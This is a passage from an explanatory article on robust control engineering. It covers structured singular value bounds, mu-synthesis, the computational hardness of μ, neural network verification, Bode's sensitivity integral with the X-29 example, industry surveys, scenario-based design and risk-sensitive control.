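As d approaches zero, the guaranteed tolerance approaches 2, the true value. Without rescaling, the engineer would have underestimated the tolerance by a factor of 500.

A computer can find the best D reliably. Packard and Doyle write the condition σ(DMD⁻¹) < β as

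MᴴPM − β²P < 0, with P = D²

where Mᴴ is the conjugate transpose of M and "< 0" means that all the eigenvalues are negative. The unknown P appears only linearly, so the search is convex, meaning that it has no false minimum in which an algorithm could get stuck. The bound equals μ for certain simple structures, such as up to three full complex blocks. For other structures a gap can remain.

Uncertain masses and stiffnesses are real numbers, and treating them as complex can make the analysis much more conservative. If one real error δ changes both of the satellite's gains equally, the satellite is stable for any δ above −1. A complex δ also allows phase shifts, and a common shift of 5.7 degrees is enough for instability, so the complex calculation guarantees a tolerance of only about 10 per cent. To reduce this conservatism, engineers add a second family of scaling matrices, called G, to account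 for the fact that a real number has no phase.

### A lower bound from searching for the worst case

An upper bound on μ guarantees that no Δ below a certain size destabilises the loop. To find out whether the guarantee is pessimistic, engineers look for the smallest destabilising Δ they can find, which gives a lower bound on μ. NASA teaches engineers to turn the two into limits on the stability margin:

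1/(upper bound on μ) ≤ margin ≤ 1/(lower bound on μ)

Packard, Fan and Doyle (1988), in *A power method for the structured singular value*, adapted a standard method for finding eigenvalues. The standard method repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and rescales it, which usually turns the vector towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The version for μ alternates between multiplying by M and by its conjugate transpose. Between multiplications, it adjusts the vector block by block so that the result corresponds to an allowed Δ. The method finds the spectral radius when Δ is a single repeated number, and the largest singular value when Δ is a single full block.

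For mixed structures, the iteration may cycle without settling, or settle on a Δ that is larger than necessary. But Packard and Doyle report that it works well in practice, and that its computing time grows roughly with the square of the problem's size. Engineers can restart it from several points and keep the best result. In 1997, Young and Doyle extended the method to mixtures of real and complex errors, aiming for an algorithm that "usually gives good answers" in polynomial time.

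As with a disk margin, the engineer can simulate the destabilising error that the search finds, and judge whether it could occur.

### Designing a controller with mu-synthesis

The satellite's weakness comes from its controller. A different controller can combine the two measurements to recover x and y and then set u₁ = −x and u₂ = −y. It makes no attempt to cancel the effect of the spin. The stability condition becomes

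(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) + 100 > 0

which holds for every pair of errors above −100 per cent. The peak of μ falls from 10.05 to 1. The price is that the two rates now swing back and forth at 10 radians per second as they decay.

For larger plants, engineers use mu-synthesis to look for such a controller. They would like to choose the controller K and the scaling D together so as to minimise the peak of σ(DMD⁻¹), where M depends on K. Packard and Doyle note that nobody had found a convex method for this joint problem, even though choosing D for a given controller is convex. The usual procedure, called D–K iteration, alternates between the two:

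1. Start with D equal to the identity matrix.
2. Hold D fixed and compute the H-infinity controller for the rescaled plant.
3. Hold the controller fixed and find the best D at each frequency.
4. Approximate these values of D by a stable transfer function and return to step 2.

Apart from errors in step 4, no step makes the bound worse, but the procedure can still stop at a suboptimal controller. A walker who can move only north–south or east–west can get stuck in a similar way in a steep diagonal valley, even though there is lower ground further along. The controller also becomes more complex, because an H-infinity controller has as many states as the plant it is designed for, and step 4 adds the states of D to the plant.

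Engineers still use mu-synthesis. *Structured μ-Synthesis for Nanopositioners under Payload-Induced Uncertainties* (Araga, Natu and HosseinNia, 2026) applies it to nanopositioners, devices that make extremely small movements and whose dynamics change with the load they carry.

### Why exact computation is hard

With two uncertain gains, an engineer can write down the stability condition and solve it. With 20 uncertain real numbers, there are about a million combinations in which every number takes its highest or lowest value, and the worst case may lie between these extremes.

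Complexity theory makes it unlikely that a better method could avoid checking so many combinations in general. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for every problem in a large class called NP, which nobody has found. A method is fast if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, a belief usually written as P ≠ NP.

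Braatz, Young and colleagues (1994), in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation*, prove that μ is NP-hard for purely real errors and for mixtures of real and complex ones. They start from a problem already known to be hard, which is to find the largest value of

|xᵀAx + pᵀx + c|

when each entry of x lies between two limits and A can be any symmetric matrix. They write each entry as the midpoint of its range plus an unknown δ, between −1 and 1, times half the width of the range. These δs are now uncertain parameters, like the gains of the satellite's actuators. A signal that passes through the δs, then through A, then through the δs again is multiplied by products such as δ₁δ₂, which reproduce the quadratic term. The quadratic expression has become the gain of an uncertain system. To ask whether it can reach a value k is to ask whether the system violates a performance requirement, and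 μ answers that question. A fast method for μ would therefore solve the original problem.

Toker and Özbay (1998) show in *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation and related problems* that computing μ for a matrix is NP-hard even when all the uncertainties are purely complex. Checking the peak of μ over frequency and designing a controller to keep it below 1 are also NP-hard in this case.

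An engineer might settle for a rough estimate, but Fu (1997), in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*, proves that even this is hard for real errors. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₃ or not x₆ or x₈". Fu represents true by 1 and false by 0, and counts the true terms in each clause. In the example, the count is

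y = x₃ + (1 − x₆) + x₈

A clause holds if its count is 1, 2 or 3. Fu then adds up two kinds of penalty:

f(x) = Σ xᵢ²(xᵢ − 1)² + Σ (1 − yⱼ)²(1 − yⱼ/2)²(1 − yⱼ/3)²

The first sum is zero only if every variable is 0 or 1, and the second is then zero only if every clause holds. So f can reach zero only if the clauses have a solution. Fu then constructs a matrix M for which f(x), apart from a constant factor, equals det(I − ΔM), where Δ has the variables repeated along its diagonal. If the clauses have a solution, some Δ makes the determinant zero, so μ is positive; otherwise μ is zero.

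Fu concludes that no fast algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor for real μ unless P = NP. Even an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of a billion of μ would have to be zero exactly when μ is zero, so computing it would solve 3-SAT. μ is easier to approximate when the errors are complex, because the D-scaling bound exceeds μ by at most a factor proportional to the size of the matrix.

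These hardness results concern worst-case problems. Braatz and colleagues point out that practical algorithms exist for other NP-hard problems, and they expect a combination of approximation and search to work for computing μ in typical cases.

### How tight the bounds are in practice

ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, tested this on 36 problems from the literature. These include a bus steering system, a hard disk drive, the space shuttle and a biochemical network whose Δ has 507 rows. In 29 problems all the errors are real, and in the other seven some or all are complex.

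For the real problems, ONERA compared eight ways of computing a lower bound. The power method often failed to converge, especially at the frequencies where μ peaks. The best method changes the uncertain parameters in small steps that push one of the loop's natural modes towards instability. It took less than a second on average for 28 of the problems and 47 seconds for the biochemical network.

The best lower bound and the upper bound differed by 12.71 per cent on average. To find out which bound was less accurate, ONERA applied branch and bound to the upper bound in the ten problems where a gap remained. This method splits the range of a parameter in two and computes a bound for each half, which is usually tighter because the parameter varies less. It discards any half whose upper bound is below the best lower bound found so far, and splits the others again. The average gap over all 29 problems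 fell to 0.95 per cent, so the lower bounds had been nearly exact and most of the gap came from the upper bounds. But the splitting sometimes took a very long time, as expected from the hardness results.

| Problems | Number | Average gap between bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors, before splitting | 29 | 12.71% |
| Real errors, after splitting | 29 | 0.95% |
| Complex or mixed errors | 7 | None |

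On the seven complex and mixed problems, an improved power method found the exact value of μ in 1.1 seconds on average. ONERA develops the software that performed best, but anyone can check its lower bounds, because each comes with a destabilising Δ. For engineering problems of this size, the bounds are usually good enough, despite the theoretical worst case.

Engineers usually compute μ at a finite list of frequencies, and a lightly damped structure can have a peak in μ narrow enough to fall between them. If the computation misses the peak, the computed margin is too large and the guarantee is false. ONERA describes methods that avoid this by extending each upper bound to an interval of frequencies until the intervals cover the whole range.

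### The same difficulty in neural networks

Researchers who verify neural networks face a similar problem. They choose a set of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel, and try to prove that the network's output is acceptable for all of them. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons. Each neuron is on when its input is positive, and outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once the on–off pattern is fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

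This problem is also NP-hard, and a test in an annual competition for verification software shows why. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that encode 3-SAT problems. One output reaches 1 only if every clause holds, and another becomes positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. The two outputs serve the same purposes as the two sums in Fu's polynomial. A fast method for finding inputs that make both outputs acceptable would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

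Verification tools also rely on bounds and splitting. Take the function

h(x) = max(0, x) − ½ max(0, 2x)

for x between −1 and 1. It is always zero, but a tool that bounds each neuron separately cannot see this. It replaces the first neuron by a line that lies above it, (x + 1)/2, and the second by a line that lies below it, 2αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. This gives

h(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

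The bound is 1 with α = 0 and ½ with the best choice, α = ½. Any allowed α gives a valid bound, just as any allowed D gives a valid bound on μ, so a computer can search for the α that gives the tightest bound. To remove the remaining error, the tool splits the problem at x = 0. Both neurons are linear on each side, and the bound is exactly zero.

The winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines these two steps and runs them on graphics processors. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third among the seven tools ranked. Each tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. The competition included the following networks:

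| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Image classification with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Image classification with VGG-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |

The number of parameters is a poor measure of what the tools can do. The image generators are large, but only five of their inputs vary. For VGG-16, some properties let a single pixel change and others let every pixel change. The transformers are much smaller, but their proposers expected them to be hard to verify, so they reduced them to two or three layers. These transformers classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and the properties let each pixel change by only 1/255 of its range. Even VGG-16 is thousands of times smaller than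 the largest generative models.

Some tools give up certainty to handle larger networks. NNV, which came fifth, includes a statistical method that scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The tools can also contain bugs, so the 2025 competition included problems with counterexamples that are hard to find by ordinary search. If a tool reports a proof for any of these problems, the proof is wrong. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

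Most of these tests cover a single pass through a network, whereas a μ calculation covers a feedback loop that runs indefinitely. The drone problem is closer to a control problem. It replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network so that a tool can analyse the drone and its controller together. A proof of stability therefore applies to the drone only to the extent that the network describes its motion accurately.

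## What did worst-case guarantees cost?

A worst-case guarantee reduces performance and creates extra work for engineers. Some of the performance loss is inherent in feedback, and no design method can recover it. Performance falls further when the guarantee covers plants that cannot occur. The extra work is choosing weights, running complicated controllers and checking that small changes to a controller do no harm.

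### Bode's integral

Hendrik Bode, who introduced the gain and phase margins, published a more basic limit on feedback in 1945. It concerns the sensitivity S, which gives the error as a fraction of what it would be without feedback. In its general form,

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π (p₁ + p₂ + …)

The integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. The p's are the rates at which the unstable modes of the plant and controller grow without feedback. The equation holds for every controller that stabilises the loop, provided the loop gain falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies.

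ln|S| is negative where feedback reduces errors and positive where it amplifies them. If nothing in the loop is unstable on its own, the right-hand side is zero and the two areas cancel. If the plant is unstable, the area of amplification is larger.

This limit does not apply to the delay-free model of the cart, because its loop gain falls only as 1/ω and S stays below 1 at every frequency. With the delay, the integral is exactly zero, so a higher k reduced the tracking error at low frequencies but raised the peak of S.

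Stein (2003), in the printed version of his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Stein argues that this limit matters in practice. Some theorists thought it hardly did, since a designer can spread the dirt in a very thin layer over an infinite range of frequencies, but he replies that a thin layer requires the loop gain to follow a precise curve over a wide range, and that no hardware is so predictable. Above a certain frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth Ωₐ, engineers can only make sure that the loop gain falls quickly, so almost all the amplification must fit below Ωₐ.

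If S has the same size throughout that band, its lowest possible value is

s = exp(πp / Ωₐ)

This explains why a short stick is harder to balance on a hand than a long one. A stick of length ℓ with its weight at the top falls at a rate p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, and Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. With a bandwidth of 12.5, s is 2.2 for a one-metre stick and 4.2 for a 30-centimetre stick. When s is 4.2, the loop gain curve passes within 0.24 of the critical point −1, so a slight timing error is enough to drop the stick.

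### The X-29

The X-29 research aeroplane had forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds to reduce drag. At lower speeds the lift acted further forward, which made it far more unstable. In some conditions a pitching error grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling every 0.12 seconds.

Stein estimates the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second. The fuselage began to bend at about that frequency, and the flight computers, which updated 80 times a second, could not pass faster signals accurately. The actuators worked up to about 70 radians per second and the sensors up to 120, so improving them would not have increased the available bandwidth.

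Stein then assumes a favourable shape for S. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁ = 3 radians per second, so that the aircraft follows slow commands well, and stays flat from there to Ωₐ. Putting this shape into Bode's integral gives

ln s = (πp + Ω₁) / Ωₐ = (6π + 3) / 40 = 0.55

so s is about 1.7. The corresponding phase margin is 2 arcsin(1/2s), or about 34 degrees, and Stein obtained 35 degrees with a slightly rounded version of the curve that a real controller could produce. The military specification required 45 degrees and 6 decibels. To reach 45 degrees with the same shape, the X-29 would have needed an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second, twice what it had.

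Strictly, the integral limits the peak of S, not the phase margin. A controller could gain some phase margin by letting S rise higher at other frequencies, but this brings the loop closer to −1 there and tends to use up the gain margin. Several teams tried and failed to find a controller that met the specification, so the X-29 flew under a special exemption. The margins engineers measured in flight closely matched Stein's curve. The aircraft completed 374 test flights without an accident, which suggests that the specification was stricter than this aircraft needed.

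The design teams had used automated optimisation from the start, which kept them from seeing the limit. According to Stein, they accepted that the problem was unavoidable only late in the project, after heated arguments. The calculation above takes a few lines, and they could have done it first. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate of the instability, but for the X-29 the ratio was 6.7.

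Actuator limits are another problem for unstable plants. Once the aircraft has pitched so far that full deflection of its control surfaces cannot stop the motion, no control law can recover it. A limit on how fast the surfaces move has a similar effect because it lowers the available bandwidth for large motions. A prototype of the Saab Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed in February 1989 after its actuators saturated and the control loop began to oscillate. Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons before another redesign succeeded.

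### Conservatism

Bode's integral applies even when engineers know exactly how wrong their model can be. Usually they don't know, and they choose an uncertainty set that is too large. This raises the lowest achievable s because it shrinks Stein's available bandwidth, which is roughly the range of frequencies where the relative error bound |W| stays well below 1. If the X-29's engineers had overestimated the error and assumed an available bandwidth of 30 radians per second, the lowest s would have been 2.1 and the phase margin 28 degrees.

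How engineers describe an error can matter more than how large it is. The simplest bound on the cart's delay ruled out more than a third of the safe gains, and treating the satellite's common gain error as a complex number left out most of the error the satellite could actually tolerate. In ONERA's tests, loose bounds on μ added much less conservatism once the software had split the parameter ranges.

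Covering plants that really can occur also has a price, and an example from *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) lets one measure it. Random noise disturbs a plant's output. A sensor measures the noise w, and a compensator adds a correction to the plant's input:

uₜ = k₁wₜ + k₂wₜ₋₁

The best compensator for the nominal plant has k₁ = −0.2 and k₂ = −0.5, and it cancels the noise completely. But the plant's four coefficients depend on two uncertain numbers, and the robust compensator, designed for the whole set of possible plants, has k₁ = −0.50 and k₂ = −0.53. On the nominal plant, the robust compensator leaves an output variance of 0.12, compared with 0.48 for no compensator, so it gives up about a quarter of the possible improvement. On the least favourable plants in the set, the variance reaches about 5 with the nominal compensator,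 while the robust one keeps it to 1.16 on at least 99 per cent of the set.

Whether a worst-case guarantee is worth the loss in average performance depends on how often the plant is far from nominal. This was true of the cart's H-infinity controller, which had a 13 per cent higher average cost. If the plant never strays from nominal, the loss brings no benefit.

Robust controllers also have a reputation for being sluggish, because a slow controller stays within the frequencies where the model is accurate. But slowing a controller does not always make it perform worse. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy describe SORCE, a NASA satellite launched in 2003 to measure sunlight. Its engineers first made the pointing controller as fast as they could while keeping margins of 7 to 8 decibels and 45 degrees. Noise from the star trackers then caused most of the pointing error, because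 it fell at frequencies where S was above 1. The engineers halved the bandwidth, which raised the margins to about 15 decibels and 60 degrees and reduced the pointing error in a detailed simulation.

### Complex and fragile controllers

If a plant model has ten states and the weights add six, an H-infinity controller with one input and one output has 16 states and more than 30 coefficients, compared with three for a PID controller. An operator who finds a PID loop too slow can raise one gain and watch what happens. The H-infinity coefficients have no individual meaning, so to adjust that controller someone has to change a weight and recompute the whole controller.

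According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), a better way of tuning PID controllers may affect only the person who tunes the loop. To adopt an H-infinity controller, a company also needs new real-time software, a way of obtaining plant models and often a tuning tool that non-experts can use without making mistakes.

Engineers also found that a loop designed to tolerate errors in the plant may still fail because of a tiny error in the controller. Keel and Bhattacharyya's *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (1997) showed this with examples of optimal and robust designs, including H-infinity and μ designs, in which vanishingly small changes in the controller's coefficients made the closed loop unstable. Such changes are hard to avoid, since computers round numbers and operators adjust settings.

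A variant of the cart shows how this can happen. The cart now drifts away from the target at a speed equal to its distance from it, and the delay is still 0.1 seconds. The loop is stable for k between 1 and 15.1, so it tolerates an increase in gain by a factor of up to 15.1/k. If the designer asks only for the greatest tolerance to an increase, the best k is as close to 1 as possible. With k = 1.001, the loop remains stable under a fifteenfold increase in gain, but a decrease of 0.1 per cent makes it unstable. The optimisation removed almost all protection against a decrease because the designer had not asked for any.

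Pertti Mäkilä objected to the paper, arguing that the problem was well known, that the examples were poorly chosen, and that designers could fix it by changing either the optimisation criterion or the controller's implementation. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all four points in a reply published with his objections as *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (1998).

Both proposed remedies work in simple cases. For the drifting cart, a criterion that counts decreases as well as increases would choose a k near 3.9, which tolerates a change by a factor of 3.9 in either direction. Implementation matters because the modes of a high-order controller can be very sensitive to its coefficients. A controller with ten identical stages, each decaying at a rate of 1 per second, has the denominator (s + 1)¹⁰ when written as a single polynomial. Changing the last coefficient by one part in ten billion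 moves the decay rates by up to ten per cent. If the engineer programs the ten stages separately, the same relative change in one stage has almost no effect.

Fragility is also not inherent in H-infinity design, since some controllers come close to the optimal cost without being fragile. Keel and Bhattacharyya themselves observe that the fragility usually appears as extremely poor gain and phase margins, so an engineer who checks these margins after every design, as LQG had already made necessary, would catch most fragile controllers. The examples give engineers a strong reason to check an optimal design before trusting it, but less reason to reject the methods.

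### How widely industry uses robust control

In March 2018 the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked its 77 members how much impact various methods had had in practice, and 66 replied. The survey included model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer repeatedly plans a sequence of inputs within the plant's limits and applies only the first. IFAC (2019) published these results:

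| Method | High impact | Low or no impact | High impact expected in future |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 44% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |

*Industry engagement with control research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that 36 per cent of respondents from aerospace saw a high impact for robust control, compared with 10 per cent from the car industry and 9 per cent from process industries such as oil refining.

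These figures are opinions rather than counts of working controllers, and only 14 respondents had an aerospace background. Samad and colleagues, who are members of the committee, believe the survey understates the use of advanced methods, because companies keep successful applications secret and engineers know little about other industries. Robust control can also contribute without running in the final product. Airliners still fly with PID loops whose gains change with flight condition, partly because certifying anything new takes so long. But aircraft makers use advanced methods extensively to design and verify those loops.

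The order of the first three methods is still credible. *The people behind feedback and machines* (2026) likewise reports that PID controllers make up the overwhelming majority of basic loops in the process industries, and that MPC runs refineries and chemical plants. The IEEE Control Systems Society says PID is successful because it works reasonably well in most applications, is easy to tune and generally needs no model of the process.

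MPC also needs a model and may need a faster computer, so complexity alone cannot explain why robust control lags behind it. One difference is that MPC came from industry rather than academic theory. Another is that MPC can earn a company money every day by running a plant closer to its most profitable limits, whereas a robustness guarantee helps only when the plant differs from the model. In a refinery, an engineer on site can also retune a loop that performs badly. Aircraft makers cannot do this in flight, which may be why aerospace engineers rate robust control more highly.

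### Tuning a simple controller with H-infinity methods

Engineers can avoid much of the complexity by keeping a simple controller and using the H-infinity norm only to tune it. In fixed-structure H-infinity tuning, the engineer chooses the controller's form, such as PID with a filter, and a computer searches for the coefficients that give the lowest weighted norm.

Suppose that the controller for the cart with its delay has the form u = k(r − y), and that the engineer wants a tracking error of at most 10 per cent at 0.5 radians per second and a peak of S of at most 1.6. The computer divides each achieved value by its limit and chooses k to minimise the larger ratio. Lowering k increases the tracking-error ratio, while raising it increases the ratio for the peak of S. The two ratios are equal at about k = 5, where both are close to 1, so this controller just meets the requirements.

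The search is easy with one coefficient, but with several it is generally not convex, so it may stop at a controller that is only locally optimal. Engineers usually start the search from several points to reduce this risk. They can also no longer use the two Riccati equations to determine whether a target is achievable, and a failed search does not prove that no controller of the chosen form would achieve it.

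The robustness guarantee doesn't depend on how the computer found the coefficients, because the engineer can compute the norm of the finished loop and apply the small-gain test to it. The controller also runs on existing PID hardware, and operators can still adjust it by hand, although they should then repeat the test.

### From all plants to nearly all

The scenario approach reduces a different burden, the computation needed to cover an infinite set of plants. *The scenario approach to robust control design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) proposed the method for a class of problems that includes NP-hard ones. The designer draws N plants at random from the uncertainty set and finds the best controller for those plants alone.

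This may seem naive, since the controller has met only a finite number of plants. But Campi and colleagues give a bound on how many plants are enough. If the design problem is convex and

N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + d)

then, with probability at least 1 − β, the controller meets the requirement on all plants except a fraction of at most ε. Here d is the number of quantities that the computer optimises. β is the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

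The noise compensator described above came from this method. The computer chose k₁, k₂ and the bound on the variance, so d = 3. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰,

N ≥ 200 × (23.03 + 3) = 5,205.2

so the designers drew 5,206 plants. An ordinary optimisation program solved the resulting problem easily. Reducing β to 10⁻²⁰ would raise N only to about 9,800, so the designer can make the risk of a bad sample negligible. Reducing ε is more expensive, because a tenfold reduction requires ten times as many plants.

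The sample-size formula does not include the number of uncertain parameters, so a plant with 20 needs no more samples than a plant with two.

In return, the designer gives up a guarantee that covers every plant. The new guarantee does not limit how badly the controller performs on the remaining fraction ε, where the loop may even be unstable. The designer must also supply a probability distribution, which a worst-case guarantee does not need. Campi and colleagues note that the distribution sometimes expresses how likely each plant is and sometimes only how much the designer cares about it. In the second case, ε is not a probability of failure.

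Suppose a designer samples the cart's delay evenly between 0 and 0.1 seconds and obtains a guarantee for 99 per cent of this range. The controller may still fail for delays between 0.099 and 0.1 seconds. If the manufacturer fits every cart with the same slow motor, which has a delay of 0.1 seconds, every cart may fail.

The original bound also requires convexity, which many controller design problems lack. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) remove this condition by assessing the guarantee only after the computer has found a solution. They look for a small subset of the samples that alone leads to the same solution. The smaller this subset, the stronger the guarantee. The designer therefore learns ε only at the end and may have to draw more samples if ε is too large.

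## Is there a middle way between the average case and the worst case?

LQG minimises the average cost over random noise, and H-infinity control limits the effect of the worst disturbance. Risk-sensitive control lies between the two. It treats the noise as random but gives high-cost outcomes extra weight, and a single parameter, θ, sets how much.

### An exponential penalty

David Jacobson introduced the method in 1973 for linear plants whose full state is measured. Peter Whittle solved the case of incomplete, noisy measurements in 1981. Let C be the quadratic cost of one run, which varies from run to run because of the noise. The designer minimises

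J_θ = (2/θ) log E exp(θC/2)

where E is the average over the noise. The exponential gives costly runs a disproportionate weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of cost. For small θ,

J_θ ≈ E[C] + (θ/4) Var[C]

At θ = 0 this is the ordinary average cost, and a positive θ adds a penalty for variability. A negative θ rewards variability, which *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) describes as risk-seeking.

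In an example from Stanford University's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, a moderately risk-averse controller has a 5 per cent higher average cost than LQR and an 8 per cent lower standard deviation. A more risk-averse controller has a 20 per cent higher average cost than LQR, but its standard deviation is only 10 per cent lower.

### The link to H-infinity control

Take the cart without its delay, dx/dt = u + w, and let w be white noise of unit intensity. The running cost is x² + u², as in the game against the wind. Let px² be the part of the future cost that depends on the cart's position. Over a very short time, the noise changes px² by a random amount with variance 4p²x² per unit of time, and the charge of θ/4 turns this into an extra cost of θp²x². At the optimum, the running cost, the controller's effect on px² and this charge add up to zero:

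x² + u² + 2pxu + θp²x² = 0

The best u is −px, which leaves

1 − (1 − θ)p² = 0

This is the equation from the H-infinity game, with θ in place of 1/γ². Each level of risk aversion therefore gives the same controller as one value of γ. The table shows the average and variance of the cost per unit of time:

| θ | Matching γ | Controller gain | Average cost | Variance of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
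| 0 | No limit (LQR) | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.77 |
| 0.64 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.13 | 1.54 |
| 0.91 | 1.05 | 3.28 | 1.79 | 1.96 |
| 0.98 | 1.01 | 7.12 | 3.63 | 3.70 |

The variance is lowest near θ = 0.67. Raising θ further worsens both the average and the variance, and reduces only the chance of extremely bad runs.

Those runs also explain why θ corresponds to 1/γ². The probability that the noise has a large energy e falls roughly like exp(−e/2). If the controller's worst-case gain is g, such a run can have a cost of g²e, which the exponential weights by exp(θg²e/2). The weight times the probability is exp((θg² − 1)e/2), which shrinks as e grows only if g is below 1/√θ. Otherwise the product doesn't shrink as runs become rarer, and J_θ is infinite.

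For LQR, whose worst-case gain is 1.41, J_θ becomes infinite once θ exceeds 0.5. The approximation by mean and variance doesn't show this at all. At θ = 0.64 it puts J_θ at 1.32 for LQR and 1.38 for the risk-sensitive controller, so LQR appears better even though its true J_θ is infinite.

No controller for the cart has a worst-case gain of 1 or less, so at θ = 1 every controller's long-run cost is infinite. Whittle called this point "neurotic breakdown". The designer has become so pessimistic that no action seems better than any other.

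For a general linear loop G, the long-run risk-sensitive cost per unit of time is

−(γ²/2π) ∫ ln(1 − |G(jω)|²/γ²) dω, with γ² = 1/θ

as long as the peak of |G| stays below γ. At frequencies where |G| is far below γ, the integrand, including the factor −γ², is almost |G|², as in the H2 norm. As |G| approaches γ, it grows without limit. The formula therefore measures the area under the curve, like LQG, and adds a steep penalty for peaks.

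Usually many controllers keep the H-infinity norm below a given γ. In *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, Glover and Doyle (1988) show that the one that maximises an entropy integral (essentially the expression above with its sign reversed) is the steady-state risk-sensitive controller. The two Riccati equations of H-infinity design produce this same controller, so an engineer who uses them with a γ above the minimum has already chosen a compromise between the average and the worst case.

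### Every noise distribution, at a price

Risk-sensitive control can also be read as protection against a wrong noise model. Let μ be the nominal distribution of the noise and ν some other distribution. Their relative entropy,

R(ν‖μ) = ∫ ν log(ν/μ)

is zero if the two are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The two readings are linked by an identity:

(2/θ) log E_μ exp(θC/2) = max over ν of { E_ν[C] − (2/θ) R(ν‖μ) }

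*Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) gives a short proof. It defines ν₀ as μ multiplied by exp(θC/2) and rescaled so that the total probability is 1. Substituting ν₀ into the definition of relative entropy shows that, for any ν, the expression in braces equals the left-hand side minus (2/θ)R(ν‖ν₀). Relative entropy is never negative, so the maximum is the left-hand side, and ν₀ attains it.

The right-hand side describes an opponent who may choose any noise distribution but pays for moving away from the nominal one. Rearranging gives a bound that holds for every ν:

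E_ν[C] ≤ J_θ + (2/θ) R(ν‖μ)

Adding a wind to white noise produces a relative entropy, measured against the original noise, equal to half the wind's energy. The opponent's penalty is therefore γ² per unit of wind energy, as in the H-infinity game.

Suppose a steady wind of speed 1 adds to the noise on the cart. For the controller with θ = 0.64, the bound on the average cost is 1.67 + 1.56 = 3.23, and the actual cost is 2.49. LQR has a cost of 3.00 in the same wind, although it has the lower cost of the two without wind.

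This bound weakens gradually as the real noise departs from the model, whereas a guarantee for an uncertainty set applies only within that set. However, the bound sets no fixed upper limit on the cost.

Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, brought this reading into economics. They show that someone who trusts a linear model but dislikes risk follows the same decision rule as someone who is indifferent to risk but distrusts the model. In their example, a consumer who doubts a forecast of future income saves more, as a more patient consumer would. An observer who sees only the decisions cannot tell which motive produced them.

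The bound is less useful when the plant itself is wrong. If a plant error makes the loop unstable, the equivalent wind has infinite energy, and the bound is infinite too. Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, deal with this by going back to a set. They describe uncertainty by a limit on relative entropy, which in Petersen's later account takes the form

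R(ν‖μ) ≤ E_ν[½ Σ‖z‖² + d]

Here z is a signal inside the loop, such as the command to an actuator, and d is a fixed allowance. The permitted departure grows with z, so the set includes every plant error that is driven by z and has an H-infinity norm of at most 1. For a fixed θ, minimising the worst average cost over this set becomes a risk-sensitive problem, which the engineer can solve with Riccati equations. A computer then searches for the θ with the lowest guaranteed cost.

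Petersen tests the method on an unstable two-state plant whose actuator gain may differ from the model's by up to 50 per cent in either direction. The search gives θ = 0.85. The resulting controller performs slightly worse than LQG at the nominal gain but much better over the whole range.

### Choosing θ

An engineer without such a set has to choose θ directly, and no value is moderate for every problem. For example, doubling the weights in the cart's cost does not change the LQR controller, but it lowers the breakdown value of θ from 1 to 0.5.

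Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, propose a test based on data:

1. Choose a θ and compute the opponent's worst-case model.
2. Simulate records as long as the real one, some from the nominal model and some from the worst-case model.
3. Count how often a likelihood-ratio test attributes a record to the wrong model.
4. Adjust θ until this error rate is reasonable.

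If the test is almost never wrong, the designer could probably have ruled out the worst-case model from the real data already, and so is guarding against something implausible. If it is wrong nearly half the time, the data cannot separate the two models and a higher θ may be sensible. The method replaces an obscure parameter with a probability that people can discuss, though somebody still has to decide what error rate is reasonable. It is also of little use for changes that have not happened yet, because past data do not reflect them.

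### Distributionally robust LQG

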